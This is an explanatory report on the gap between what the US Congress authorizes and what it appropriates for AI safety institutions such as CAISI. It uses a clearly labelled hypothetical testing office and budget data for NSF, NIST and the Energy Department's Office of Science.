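# The gap between authorizing and funding AI safety institutions in legislatures

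## How a legislature creates an office and how it pays for it

Governments have begun to set up bodies that test advanced AI systems, study their risks or oversee their use. Those that do the testing are usually called AI safety institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's measurement and standards agency.

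An AI safety institution needs legal permission to act and money to act with, and the US Congress usually grants the two in separate laws. One law can create an office and permit $20 million a year for it, and a later law can provide $10 million or nothing. The funding gap is the permitted sum minus the sum provided for the same purpose and year. (Budget officials also use the phrase for days when an agency has no appropriation, which is better called a lapse.) When the gap is wide, an office has too few people to carry out its legal duties.

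### Permission and money

An enabling statute creates an office or gives it its duties. An authorization of appropriations, which may be part of the enabling statute or a separate law, permits Congress to provide money for a purpose, often up to a stated sum, but provides none itself. Only an appropriation, a provision that lets an agency commit public money, gives the office money to spend. *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the spending law handbook by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes this as the normal sequence and warns that many laws depart from it. GAO ruled in 1937 that an agency may not sign contracts based on an authorization alone.

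In each chamber, the committee responsible for a subject, such as science, drafts the enabling statute and the authorization of appropriations, while the appropriations committee drafts the appropriation. The appropriations committee has twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one bill under a ceiling on its total (Saturno and Lynch 2022, *The Appropriations Process*). The same bill funds NIST and the Justice Department, so a testing office at NIST competes with the FBI for money under one ceiling.

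An authorization of appropriations is definite if it contains a figure and indefinite if it permits "such sums as may be necessary". GAO thinks an indefinite authorization does little except satisfy a House rule. A definite one has more effect because both chambers treat its figure as a ceiling when they debate the appropriation, but it never guarantees a minimum. In 1970 Congress authorized airport grants of "not less than" certain sums and then appropriated less. A federal appeals court held in 1977 that the lower appropriations governed.

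Congress sets discretionary funding each year, at any level it chooses. Mandatory funding continues under a standing law without a new vote each year, so an office that receives it can plan years ahead. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university research, had $9.06 billion in discretionary funds and another $204 million in mandatory funds in fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024, according to *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, whose staff do research for members of Congress. The sources of the mandatory funds include fees on visas for skilled foreign workers.

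### What House and Senate rules require

The U.S. Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, but the requirement for a prior authorization comes only from House and Senate rules. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces that requirement to 1835, when House members complained that spending bills ran late because colleagues had added contested new policy to them. In 1837 the House barred appropriations for any expenditure "not previously authorized by law", and the Senate adopted a similar rule in 1850.

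For most of the following century, authorizing laws were permanent and contained no dollar amounts. The phrase "authorized to be appropriated" came into use in the 1920s, and the policy committees gained a say over money by writing sums into their laws. Later they added expiry dates. The director of the Bureau of the Budget told Congress in 1965 that about 95 percent of programs had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the Second World War. By 1965, nearly a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal.

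Under the present House rule, any member can object to an unauthorized item in a regular appropriations bill by raising a point of order. The bill's manager then has to show that a law covers the item, and the presiding officer rules on the objection. If the manager fails, the item is removed and debate on the rest continues. An expired authorization does not count, and neither does an executive order unless it rests on a statute, which matters for any office that a president sets up without Congress. Members can also object to a sum above a definite ceiling. An exception for public works already in progress can cover a half-built road, but the House has read it narrowly and does not apply it to scientific investigations.

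The House can waive all this by unanimous consent, by passing the bill under a fast-track procedure called suspension of the rules, or by adopting a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate for one bill. According to Saturno and Lynch, the House took up its regular appropriations bills only under special rules from 2009 to the time they wrote, so a means of waiver was always available. The Senate's rule is weaker to begin with. It mainly stops individual senators from adding unauthorized money on the floor. It doesn't apply to money that the House has passed or the appropriations committee has put in, and a senator's amendment is allowed if the President has formally requested the sum.

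Once the President signs the bill, the objection no longer has any effect. No general law requires an authorization to come first, so GAO treats an enacted appropriation as carrying its own authorization. An enabling statute that gives an agency a function is enough permission to fund that function. A few statutes, including the one that created the Energy Department, do require prior authorization, but GAO regards these as instructions from Congress to itself, which Congress may ignore without any practical consequence. An office can therefore lawfully run for years on appropriations alone. The practice is common. The Congressional Budget Office's annual report *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* estimates that Congress provided $516 billion for that year for activities whose authorizations of appropriations had expired.

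### One office through one year

Suppose Congress creates an Office of Model Testing inside a science agency, and each employee costs a flat $250,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and computing. Both the office and the figure are invented.

In December the President signs the enabling statute, which authorizes appropriations of $20 million for each of the next five fiscal years, enough to employ 80 people. In February the President sends Congress the annual budget request, which is nonbinding, and requests $12 million for the office, enough for 48 people. Neither step allows the office to hire anyone. Over the spring and summer the subcommittees hold hearings and draft their bills.

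The new fiscal year begins on 1 October, usually before Congress has finished the regular bills, and this year is no exception. Saturno and Lynch count only four years since fiscal 1977 in which Congress enacted every regular bill on time, most recently fiscal 1997. When a bill is late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. Most of these laws forbid agencies to start new activities. The Office of Model Testing is a new activity and had no money last year, so for four months it has a statute and a budget request but no staff. Congress could write an exception for it, which budget staff call an anomaly, but someone has to request one and persuade Congress to include it.

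An office already operating would fare better, but it couldn't grow. If it had received $6 million the year before, it would get about $2 million for the four months, enough to keep 24 people. The hypothetical delay is realistic. A law signed on 12 November 2025 held NSF's funding at the previous year's level until 30 January 2026.

The regular act arrives on 1 February. It gives the agency $1 billion in a single research account, "of which up to $10 million" is for the testing office, leaving a funding gap of $10 million against the authorization. The $10 million could pay 40 people for a full year, or 60 for the eight months that remain. But the next year will probably open with another continuing resolution at the $10 million rate, which supports only 40, so the director aims for 40 and manages to hire five a month.

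| Date | Event | Sum | Staff that sum pays for a year | Staff at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | Authorization of appropriations | $20 million | 80 | 0 |
| February | Budget request | $12 million | 48 | 0 |
| 1 October | Continuing resolution begins | none for a new office | 0 | 0 |
| 1 February | Appropriation of "up to" a sum | $10 million | 40 | 5 |
| September | Last month of the fiscal year | same $10 million | 40 | 40 |

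The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum. The agency's head could legally give the office $4 million, enough for 16 people, and spend the other $6 million on different research in the same account. Congress can set a minimum when it wants one. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* cites a fiscal 2016 act that gave the Agriculture Department's information office roughly $44 million, of which "not less than" $28 million was for cybersecurity. It also cites a "not more than" clause that capped one kind of maternal and child health project at about $119 million. A testing office allotted "not less than" $10 million would be in a much stronger position than one allotted "up to" $10 million, though a news report would probably describe both as having a $10 million budget.

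The figure might not be in the act. Congress often provides one lump sum for an account and divides it in an explanatory statement, a document that accompanies the act. The chambers do not vote on the statement and the President does not sign it, so by itself it has no legal force. In one case, the FBI had received $500,000 for a review connected with the 11 September attacks, and the explanatory statement directed it to report its findings to the committees. The court found that the FBI had no legal duty to do so, because the act only provided money. In another dispute, GAO held that spending levels in the Small Business Administration's authorizing law took precedence over different levels in a committee report.

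Agencies mostly obey these statements anyway, because the same committees will decide their funding next year. The Supreme Court has observed that an agency that ignores congressional expectations risks "grave political consequences". Congress can also make a statement binding by writing into the act that agencies must follow its tables, as it has done for foreign aid. Without such a clause, agencies can depart from the statement. For fiscal year 2025, when Congress continued the 2024 levels for the whole year, the Energy Department listed $487.9 million as its enacted sum for geothermal technology. GAO pointed out that the 2024 explanatory statement had directed $118 million there.

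Moving money within one account is called reprogramming. Agencies can generally do this, though Congress often requires advance notice. Moving money between accounts is called a transfer and requires authority in a statute. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, received one lump sum in fiscal 2012, and its budget request had set aside part of it for an Office of Proceedings. Moving that part to other work would have been a reprogramming, which required the commission to notify the committees first. The invented testing office's parent agency could move the office's money in the same way.

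The last stage is spending. An agency uses an appropriation by entering into obligations, which are binding commitments such as signed contracts, and pays the bills afterwards. GAO's handbook, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), explains that a time-limited appropriation can support new obligations only within its period but can pay for old ones later. If the testing office signs a computing contract on 20 September, this year's money covers the bill that comes in December, but not October's salaries. At five new people a month from February, the payroll to the end of September comes to $3.75 million. If the office doesn't commit the remaining $6.25 million to contracts by 30 September, the money will go to the agency's other projects or expire. Congress can relax this deadline by making money available for several years or until the agency has spent it.

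### Four combinations

In any given year, an office can have only a current authorization of appropriations, only actual money, both, or neither. In the table, "funded" means that Congress has directed money to the office in the act or its explanatory statement.

| Case | The invented office | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized and funded | $20 million authorized, $10 million provided | It may spend what Congress provided; the $10 million gap has no legal effect |
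| Authorized and unfunded | $20 million authorized, nothing provided | Its duties remain law; it can work only if a broader account may lawfully pay |
| Funded and unauthorized | Authorization expired or never written, $10 million provided | It may spend just as freely; the money is open to objection while the bill is in Congress |
| Neither | No authorization and no directed money | It exists only if the parent agency pays for it out of general funds, within duties the agency already has |

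An office remains in law even when the legislature does not fund it. In the nineteenth century, the law fixed the salary of the American minister to Haiti at $7,500, and Congress then appropriated $5,000. The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that the smaller appropriation had not changed the salary. Likewise, an office required by law to test AI systems still has that duty in a year when Congress gives it no money.

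An office that has been authorized but not funded has no lawful way to pay its expenses. Its parent agency cannot use money set aside for another purpose. The US Information Agency, which once ran American broadcasting abroad, drew on its radio construction money when it wanted $4.6 million for an exhibition, and GAO found that it could not. Saturno notes that Congress sometimes withholds money to keep an agency from doing what a statute requires, so an office may go unfunded deliberately as well as through neglect.

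An office with an appropriation but no authorization of appropriations is legally as secure, for that year, as one that has both. It may well have an enabling statute too, since that is a separate provision. But it is more vulnerable politically. House and Senate rules require the appropriations committees to list the unauthorized programs in their bills, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, and anyone looking for programs to cut can use that list.

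An office with neither its own statute nor its own appropriation is the most exposed. A president or cabinet secretary can set one up quickly, and the parent agency can pay for it from a lump sum if the agency's existing duties cover the work, but the agency can stop paying just as quickly.

Sorting a real office into these rows can take some effort because Congress doesn't have to write authorizations in the same categories as its appropriations. If one law authorizes $20 million for "AI testing" and another provides $1 billion for "laboratory programs", no one can calculate the funding gap until the agency publishes how it divided the money.

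## Explanations of why legislatures authorize more than they fund

Congress often provides less than it authorized, and the people who run or study the process explain this in five main ways. Different committees write the authorization and appropriations laws. Members win praise for authorizing an office without having to fund it that year. The authorized sum may be a target that few people expected Congress to reach. Opponents may have accepted a new office because they could keep it small. The majority that created the office may have lost power before Congress decided how much to fund it. Several of these explanations can be true of one office, but each would produce a different pattern in budget records, so data can count against any of them.

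### Two committees and one ceiling

Richard Fenno's *The Power of the Purse* (1966), the classic study of the appropriations committees, found that members of the House committee saw themselves as guardians of the Treasury. Members of the policy committees, which write authorizations, tend to advocate for the programs they oversee. Robert Livingston, a former chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, explained in Government Executive's *Rhetoric often at odds with reality of appropriations process* (2003) that authorizing committees can pass bills without considering budget limits. James Dyer, then the Appropriations Committee's Republican staff director, said, "Appropriators traditionally have resisted the concept of fully funding anything."

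Appropriators work under a spending ceiling that is set in steps. The House and Senate are supposed to agree each spring on a budget resolution, which sets a total for discretionary spending. Each chamber's appropriations committee receives that total, called the 302(a) allocation after a section of the Congressional Budget Act, and divides it among its twelve subcommittees as 302(b) allocations. Each subcommittee then divides its share among agencies. The House Appropriations Committee's *Cole Releases Updated FY26 Subcommittee Allocations* (2025) lists the committee's split for fiscal 2026.

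| Subcommittee | Allocation ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 831.5 | 52.0% |
| Labor, Health, Education | 184.5 | 11.5% |
| Military Construction, Veterans Affairs | 152.1 | 9.5% |
| Transportation, Housing | 89.9 | 5.6% |
| Commerce, Justice, Science | 76.8 | 4.8% |
| Homeland Security | 66.4 | 4.2% |
| Energy and Water | 57.3 | 3.6% |
| National Security, State Department | 46.2 | 2.9% |
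| Interior, Environment | 38.0 | 2.4% |
| Agriculture, Food and Drug Administration | 25.5 | 1.6% |
| Financial Services | 23.2 | 1.5% |
| Legislative Branch | 6.7 | 0.4% |
| Total | 1,598.1 | 100% |

NIST and NSF both depend on the Commerce, Justice, Science line. The final act for that year provided $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). This total exceeds the House allocation mainly because it leaves out savings that budget scorekeepers subtract. The Justice Department and NASA received almost three quarters of the $82.6 billion. The FBI received $10.62 billion, slightly more than NSF's $8.75 billion and NIST's $1.85 billion combined.

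An increase for NIST therefore has to come from other programs in the same bill, unless the committee enlarges the whole allocation. For example, the House bill for fiscal 2027 would reduce total funding by $670 million, to $77.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* (2026). It would cut NSF by $1.75 billion, according to the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available* (2026). The rest of the bill would therefore gain a net $1.1 billion or so.

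The ceiling on appropriations is less rigid than it sounds, because it is a political choice that congressional leaders make every year. Congress had adopted no budget resolution when the House Appropriations Committee began work on fiscal 2026, so the committee set provisional shares with no enforceable total, as it explained in its *Interim Suballocation of Budget Allocations Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). There was no resolution for fiscal 2027 either. The National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion* (2026) calculates that the House's twelve bills for that year would raise base defense funding by $234 billion and cut base non-defense funding, which includes NIST and NSF, by $9 billion.

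If the ceiling on a subcommittee's spending causes the funding gap, the gap should narrow when the ceiling rises and widen when it falls. Programs funded by the same bill should also fall short by roughly similar proportions. If neither pattern appears in the data, the explanation is wrong.

Spending ceilings explain the gap less well for small offices. In a hypothetical example, Congress authorized $20 million for an Office of Model Testing and provided $10 million. The missing $10 million is about one dollar in every 7,700 of the subcommittee's allocation. A ceiling can explain why NSF doesn't get another $2 billion, but it can't on its own explain why the testing office doesn't get another $10 million, because the subcommittee could find that sum if enough of its members wanted to.

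### Praise for a vote that costs nothing

*Congress: The Electoral Connection* (David Mayhew, 1974) treats members of Congress as wanting reelection above all. Such members claim credit for benefits they can plausibly say they delivered, and they take positions that voters like, whether or not anything follows. In Mayhew's terms, a vote to authorize $20 million for testing AI is mostly position taking, though people usually call it credit claiming. The authorization doesn't count against that year's spending ceiling, and the sponsor can announce the full figure at once. Government Executive reported that the money provided is often far less than the sum announced at the press conference, and that a lawmaker might need days to find out what a favored program received.

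If this explanation is right, authorized sums should be most inflated for the years furthest from the vote, especially those after the next election, and popular causes should have larger gaps than obscure ones. Members who voted for the authorization should also lose interest afterwards. A researcher could check this by comparing each member's vote with the funding letters and amendments that member sponsors the next year. If most members who voted yes went on to request the full sum, that would cast doubt on the explanation.

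Committees have let more and more authorizations expire, which is hard to explain if authorizing wins members easy praise. The number of laws with expired authorizations of appropriations rose from 45 in fiscal 1988 to 270 in fiscal 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes in the Purposes and Frequency of Authorizations of Appropriations* (2015). The John Locke Foundation, a think tank that favors smaller government, argues that authorizing money hurts a member politically because it makes the member look like a big spender. In *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations*, written for a House committee on reforming Congress, the political scientist Scott Adler urged the committee to reward members for committee work and quoted a staffer's view that some committees have nearly forgotten how to renew a law.

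These observations make sense if people get praise for starting programs but very little for renewing them. Members would therefore be most tempted to authorize an impressive sum for a new program, such as an AI testing office.

### The sum as a target

Some of the people closest to the process don't regard the authorized sum as a promise. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes it as guidance from the policy committees. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidized semiconductor factories and authorized steep increases for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science. In *Congress May Miss CHIPS And Science Research Targets by Billions This December* (2022), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, similarly called the authorized sums targets and warned that they did not guarantee funding.

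An office that receives half its authorization may still have received more than it would have with no figure in the law, just as a union that asks for a 10 percent raise and settles for 6 hasn't failed. Researchers can test this by comparing appropriations and ignoring the gap. If the signal has an effect, agencies with a definite authorization should receive larger appropriations than similar agencies without one, or than they themselves received in years without one.

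NSF's history is inconclusive about whether funding targets raise appropriations, because its budget has grown quickly both with and without them. The Congressional Research Service found that when Congress set out to double NSF's budget between fiscal 1989 and 1993, appropriations rose by about 70 percent. Under two later doubling plans, appropriations rose only about 12 percent from fiscal 2008 to 2013. Between fiscal 1970 and 1988, before any doubling plan, they doubled twice, though inflation was high for much of that time.

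### Offices that opponents helped to design

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that an agency's opponents usually help design it. A bill can fail at many points in the American system, so its sponsors have to bargain with opponents, who can ask for an agency with divided authority and slow procedures. Sponsors also know they will lose power one day, so they may bind the agency with detailed rules that protect it from the next majority but make it less effective.

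Moe applied this to three regulators. He called the structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission "a means of political attack and defense", according to *Moe*, a page of reading notes on adambrown.info. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, labor groups that were unsure of their future influence imposed awkward mechanisms to force the agency to act, and business won a fragmented structure through compromise. Moe's 1990 chapter *The Politics of Structural Choice*, also summarized on adambrown.info, builds uncertainty and compromise into a general theory of bureaucracy.

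His cases concern legal structure, but the argument extends easily to money. Opponents could insist on a low authorized sum, or on an "up to" clause instead of a "not less than" clause. A low authorization need not produce a funding gap, because Congress can fund the office in full and still leave it tiny. The $20 million ceiling in a bill on CAISI could be a limit meant to keep the office weak, or it could be what the sponsors thought the work would cost.

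Opponents could also accept a generous authorization and cut the funding later in the appropriations bill, where fewer people are watching. The gap would then be largest for contested offices. Comparing contested and uncontested programs in the same bill and year would help test this. If a regulator and a chemistry program receive the same fraction of their authorized sums, opponents probably aren't using appropriations to weaken the regulator.

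Adler and Wilkerson point out in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* that most modern bills pass with bipartisan support. Skeptics may often be inside the coalition, where they can extract the concessions Moe described, or most programs may have few determined opponents. Vote totals cannot distinguish these explanations, so a researcher would need earlier drafts of the bill and interviews with the staff who negotiated it.

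### A different majority

A five-year authorization spans at least two House elections, so members who never voted for a program may decide its budget. If turnover causes the gap, appropriations should be close to the authorized amount while the Congress that wrote the authorization is still sitting, and fall further below it when party control changes.

Turnover in Congress does not explain the CHIPS and Science Act's funding gap well. By November 2022, months after enactment, the same Congress had drafted appropriations below the authorized amounts for the three science agencies. FAS put the shortfall at $2.4 billion (11 percent) in the Senate's bills and $3.2 billion (15 percent) in the House's.

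Besides cutting funds, a new majority can change policy through appropriations bills. Ryan and Minkoff, political scientists who studied this practice, conclude that winning coalitions can still make substantive policy changes by unorthodox routes when lawmaking institutions disagree. The law that sets an office's budget could therefore also change its duties, which a table of funding amounts would not show.

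### A test from NSF and NASA

The Congressional Research Service compared authorized sums with later appropriations for agencies whose authorization schedules had changed over the years. It chose the agencies for that reason, so they are not a random sample, but the comparison is useful because it holds the agency constant.

| Agency and fiscal years | What Congress authorized | Appropriation compared with authorized sum |
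|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1961–1981 | One year at a time | Under 1 percent lower on average |
| NSF, 11 years between 1969 and 1988 | One year at a time | Almost 7 percent lower on average |
| NSF, 1989–1993 | Doubling over five years | 6 percent lower, then 22 percent by the last year |
| NSF, 1999–2000 | Modest increases | Almost 3 percent lower, then almost 1 percent higher |
| NSF, 2008–2010 | Start of a seven-year doubling | 7 percent lower, then 15 percent |
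| NSF, 2011–2013 | Start of an eleven-year doubling | 8 percent lower, then 17 percent |
| NASA, 2011–2013 | Three years at once | 3 percent lower, then 12 percent |

Separate committees handled authorizations and appropriations in all of these periods, but the gap ranged from nothing to almost 24 percent, NSF's shortfall in fiscal 1969. Having separate committees therefore cannot fully explain the gap. The gap was usually small when Congress authorized one year or modest growth, and large when it authorized several years of steep growth at once. The fiscal 1969 shortfall was an exception, since Congress had authorized only one year. The overall pattern suggests that much of the gap comes from how members choose the authorized number, as one would expect if they are taking positions or setting targets.

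From fiscal 1961 to 1981, Congress passed NASA's authorization an average of 67 days before its appropriation. By then the policy committees had a fair idea of what appropriators would accept, and they may have authorized that amount. A gap of under 1 percent between the two could therefore reflect the policy committees' influence or only their ability to predict the appropriation.

The turnover explanation fits NSF's record poorly. Democrats controlled both chambers for all of the appropriations from fiscal 1989 to 1993, yet NSF's gap grew from 6 to 22 percent. They also controlled both chambers when Congress passed the fiscal 2008 to 2010 appropriations, and the gap grew by eight percentage points. A Democratic Congress passed the next authorization in its last days, and a Republican House then helped decide the appropriations for fiscal 2011 to 2013. The gap grew by nine points, only one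 more than in fiscal 2008 to 2010, even though the later period also included the spending caps and automatic cuts that Congress adopted in 2011. Coalitions can shift without a change of party control, so this does not rule out turnover, but there is little sign that it is the main cause.

Budget figures alone cannot show why an office received less than its authorized amount. A 10 percent shortfall looks the same whether a subcommittee had too little money to allocate or a senator wanted a weak office. The five explanations also don't establish how much money is enough. Half of a $20 million authorization might be plenty if a committee chose the figure because it sounded serious, but even the full amount could be too little for the office to do its job if the figure was a compromise well below the real cost.

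### The case for deciding every year

One reasonable argument against guaranteeing an office's budget in the law that creates it is that nobody knows at the start how well the office will work. When the House debated the bill that created NSF in 1950, members capped its authorization at $15 million a year after the first year, so that the agency would have to justify any request for more. Congress lifted the cap three years later to give NSF more flexibility. In 1959 a Senate committee wanted NASA to seek authorization every year because it expected "rapid and substantial changes" in the space program. The same reasoning applies to AI testing, where an office's first estimate of its needs is likely to be wrong.

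James Thurber, a political scientist who testified to the Senate Budget Committee, argued that the appropriations process provides oversight every year, even when the policy committee has let an authorization expire, and that appropriators make "mid-course corrections". Expiry dates also force reviews. Adler and Wilkerson (2013) argue in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* that Congress has used them more since the 1960s mainly to review policies regularly, before problems become crises. If Congress does nothing, a policy under a permanent law continues, while one under an expiring law ends. Thad Hall adds in *Authorizing Policy* that the interval between expiry dates gives agencies a stable period to carry out the policy. The legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker (2020) identify a related danger in *Delegation and Time*, that broad grants of power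 to agencies grow old.

All this depends on someone reviewing the program. Congress routinely funds programs after their authorizations of appropriations expire, so expiry seldom leaves "no policy", and a continuing resolution usually funds good and bad offices alike at last year's rate. In 2026 the stopgap came a month before the fiscal year began. It runs to 11 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. The Senate committee did not publish its Commerce, Justice, Science bill until 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee 2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026) notes that in recent years, when there was no agreed total, the committee published its bills without marking them up, skipping the session where members debate and amend a draft.

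Scott Adler wants to discourage Congress from neglecting reauthorization by sharply limiting the waivers that let it fund unauthorized programs and by shutting down programs that run too long on continuing resolutions. Thurber thinks new penalties for inaction would be counterproductive. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Proposals to Address "Unauthorized Appropriations" Would Likely Do More Harm Than Good* argues that such proposals would mostly add hurdles to a process that already runs late. These objections seem right for a small AI testing office, which Adler's rule could close because committees missed their deadlines, however good its work was.

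## What the budget records of US science agencies show

No AI safety office is old enough to have a long budget record. The closest substitute is the record of three science agencies for which Congress has repeatedly authorized large budget increases: NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for basic research in fields from nuclear physics to supercomputing. NIST is the most relevant because CAISI is part of it.

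Congress set multi-year targets for these agencies in four laws. The 2002 law covered only NSF. The America COMPETES Act of 2007, its 2010 successor, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 covered all three.

### NSF since 2003

NSF has the most complete series. The Congressional Research Service has compiled its authorizations, requests and appropriations for every year since the agency began. The table gives them in millions of dollars, and the appropriations exclude one-off supplemental money. The 2026 appropriation comes from the Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

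| Fiscal year | Law | Authorized | Requested | Appropriated | Appropriated as share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2002 | 5,536 | 5,036 | 5,323 | 96% |
| 2004 | 2002 | 6,391 | 5,481 | 5,589 | 87% |
| 2005 | 2002 | 7,378 | 5,745 | 5,482 | 74% |
| 2006 | 2002 | 8,520 | 5,605 | 5,589 | 66% |
| 2007 | 2002 | 9,839 | 6,020 | 5,890 | 60% |
| 2008 | 2007 | 6,600 | 6,429 | 6,125 | 93% |
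| 2009 | 2007 | 7,326 | 6,854 | 6,494 | 89% |
| 2010 | 2007 | 8,132 | 7,045 | 6,873 | 85% |
| 2011 | 2010 | 7,424 | 7,424 | 6,806 | 92% |
| 2012 | 2010 | 7,800 | 7,767 | 7,033 | 90% |
| 2013 | 2010 | 8,300 | 7,373 | 6,884 | 83% |
| 2014–2022 | none | none | 6,653 to 10,169 | 7,172 to 8,838 | – |
| 2023 | 2022 | 11,897 | 10,492 | 8,837 | 74% |
| 2024 | 2022 | 15,647 | 11,315 | 9,060 | 58% |
| 2025 | 2022 | 16,707 | 10,183 | 9,060 | 54% |
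| 2026 | 2022 | 17,832 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 49% |

Under each of the first three laws, Congress initially gave NSF 92 to 96 percent of the amount it had authorized, then fell further behind. The drop was steepest after 2002, when Congress authorized 78 percent growth in NSF's budget between 2003 and 2007 but provided 11 percent. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, NSF received 74 percent of its authorized amount in the first year and less than half by the fourth.

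Most of the gap between NSF's authorized and appropriated funding disappeared in 2008, although the appropriation rose by only $235 million. The authorized sum fell by $3.2 billion because the new law started from a much lower figure. Between 2023 and 2026 the gap tripled, as the authorized sum rose by $5.9 billion and the appropriation fell by $87 million, or about 1 percent.

A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise. After adjusting for inflation, NSF's 2025 appropriation was $195 million more than its 2003 appropriation, a rise of about 2 percent in 22 years. That figure is better evidence of how NSF's resources changed than any percentage in the table's last column.

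The table also shows that over the five years of the 2002 law, Congress authorized $37.7 billion, the President requested $27.9 billion, and Congress appropriated within $14 million of that request. The five explanations in the previous section are all about Congress, but in those years the President had not requested the full amount authorized.

From 2011 to 2013, budget requests reached 96 percent of the authorized sums, and about two thirds of the gap between authorized and appropriated sums arose in Congress. From 2023 to 2025, most of the gap came from the requests, which were $12.3 billion below the authorized total. Regular appropriations were another $5.0 billion below the requests.

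As with appropriations, none of this establishes motive, since presidents may request less only because they expect appropriators to refuse more. For 2026, Congress appropriated $9.1 billion less than NSF's authorization in the same act in which it rejected a proposed 57 percent cut. Someone who saw only the authorized and appropriated amounts might think Congress had turned against NSF that year.

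Supplemental money can narrow or close the gap between authorized and actual funding for a year. In 2009 the stimulus law gave NSF an extra $3.0 billion, bringing its total to $9.5 billion, compared with the $7.3 billion authorized. That was the only year under the four laws when NSF's funding exceeded its target. In 2023 a supplement of just over $1 billion raised NSF's funding from 74 to 83 percent of its target. Congress did not repeat the supplement, so NSF's total fell by more than $800 million the next year even though its regular appropriation rose.

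NSF had no authorization of appropriations from 2014 to 2022, because the 2010 law authorized amounts only through 2013. Its appropriation still grew from $7.2 billion to $8.8 billion over that period, and after inflation the regular appropriation peaked in 2020. The earlier doubling plans left it unclear whether authorization targets raise appropriations, and these nine years are slight evidence that they don't.

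Congress has occasionally funded a plan of this size. The Congressional Research Service notes that appropriations for the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, doubled in the five years to 2003. NSF's 2002 law took effect in the last year of that doubling, and by 2007 NSF's appropriation had grown by only about a tenth.

### NIST and the Office of Science

The most useful early figure for the other two agencies is a combined one. GAO (2013) found that Congress authorized $62.2 billion under the 2007 and 2010 laws for fiscal years 2008 to 2012 and appropriated $52.4 billion, or 84 percent. Almost all of the appropriated money went to NSF, NIST and the Office of Science. The totals probably include the Office of Science only from fiscal year 2010, because a 2005 energy law set its authorization levels for the two years before.

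NSF received 89 percent of its authorized total over those five years. With NSF subtracted from GAO's totals, everything else received a little over three quarters of its authorized amount. This is a rough calculation from two sources, but the difference is large enough that NSF very likely received a larger share of its authorized funding than the other two agencies.

Under the CHIPS and Science Act, NSF did worse than the others. The table covers the three agencies together, in billions of dollars.

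| Fiscal year | Authorized | Provided | Gap | Provided as share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22.4 | 19.6 | 2.8 | 88% |
| 2024 | 26.8 | just under 18.8 | over 8 | 70% |
| 2025 | 28.8 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 64% |

The 2023 row includes NSF's supplement. The authorized sums for 2024 and 2025, and the size of the 2024 gap, come from the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. The 2025 appropriated sum combines $8.24 billion for the Office of Science, $1.16 billion for NIST and $9.06 billion for NSF, including $234 million for NSF construction that the President later cancelled.

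NSF accounted for about three quarters of the 2025 gap. It received 54 percent of its authorized sum, while the other two agencies together received about 78 percent of theirs. The act had authorized much faster growth for NSF, so a nearly flat budget left it further behind.

Estimates made partway through the year can also be off by more than $1 billion. In 2024 the federation estimated NSF's 2025 shortfall at $6.5 billion, based on the President's request. Congress instead continued the 2024 funding level for the whole year, and the shortfall was $7.6 billion.

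### Inside the CHIPS and Science Act

The act set a funding target for each part of NSF, and some parts came much closer to their targets than others. The table compares the targets with NSF's final plan for 2024, in millions of dollars. The largest target was for the new Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships, which funds work on turning research into products.

| Part of NSF | Authorized for 2024 | Final plan | Share |
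|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships | 3,350 | 618 | 18% |
| All other research | 8,700 | 6,576 | 76% |
| Science education | 2,500 | 1,154 | 46% |
| Large construction | 355 | 234 | 66% |
| Agency operations | 710 | 448 | 63% |
| Inspector general | 27 | 24 | 90% |
| National Science Board | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Total | 15,647 | 9,060 | 58% |

The National Science Board, NSF's governing body, received everything the act authorized because the act authorized almost no growth for it. The new directorate received less than a fifth of its authorized amount. Both shares are far from the 58 percent average. A program's chance of getting its authorized sum seems to depend heavily on how far that sum exceeds its current funding, and a new office has no previous funding level for appropriators to continue.

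Other programs that the act created fell even further short of their authorized funding. By the federation's count in 2024, NSF's fellowships for entrepreneurs had received $10 million of an authorized $125 million, and the Commerce Department's regional Tech Hubs had received 5 percent of $10 billion. A set of education research centers and a plan for more research reactors at universities had received nothing.

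The federation wants Congress to spend more on science and was looking for shortfalls, so its list probably leaves out programs that did well. It also made its count less than halfway through a five-year authorization, but 5 or 8 percent after two budgets is still far behind schedule.

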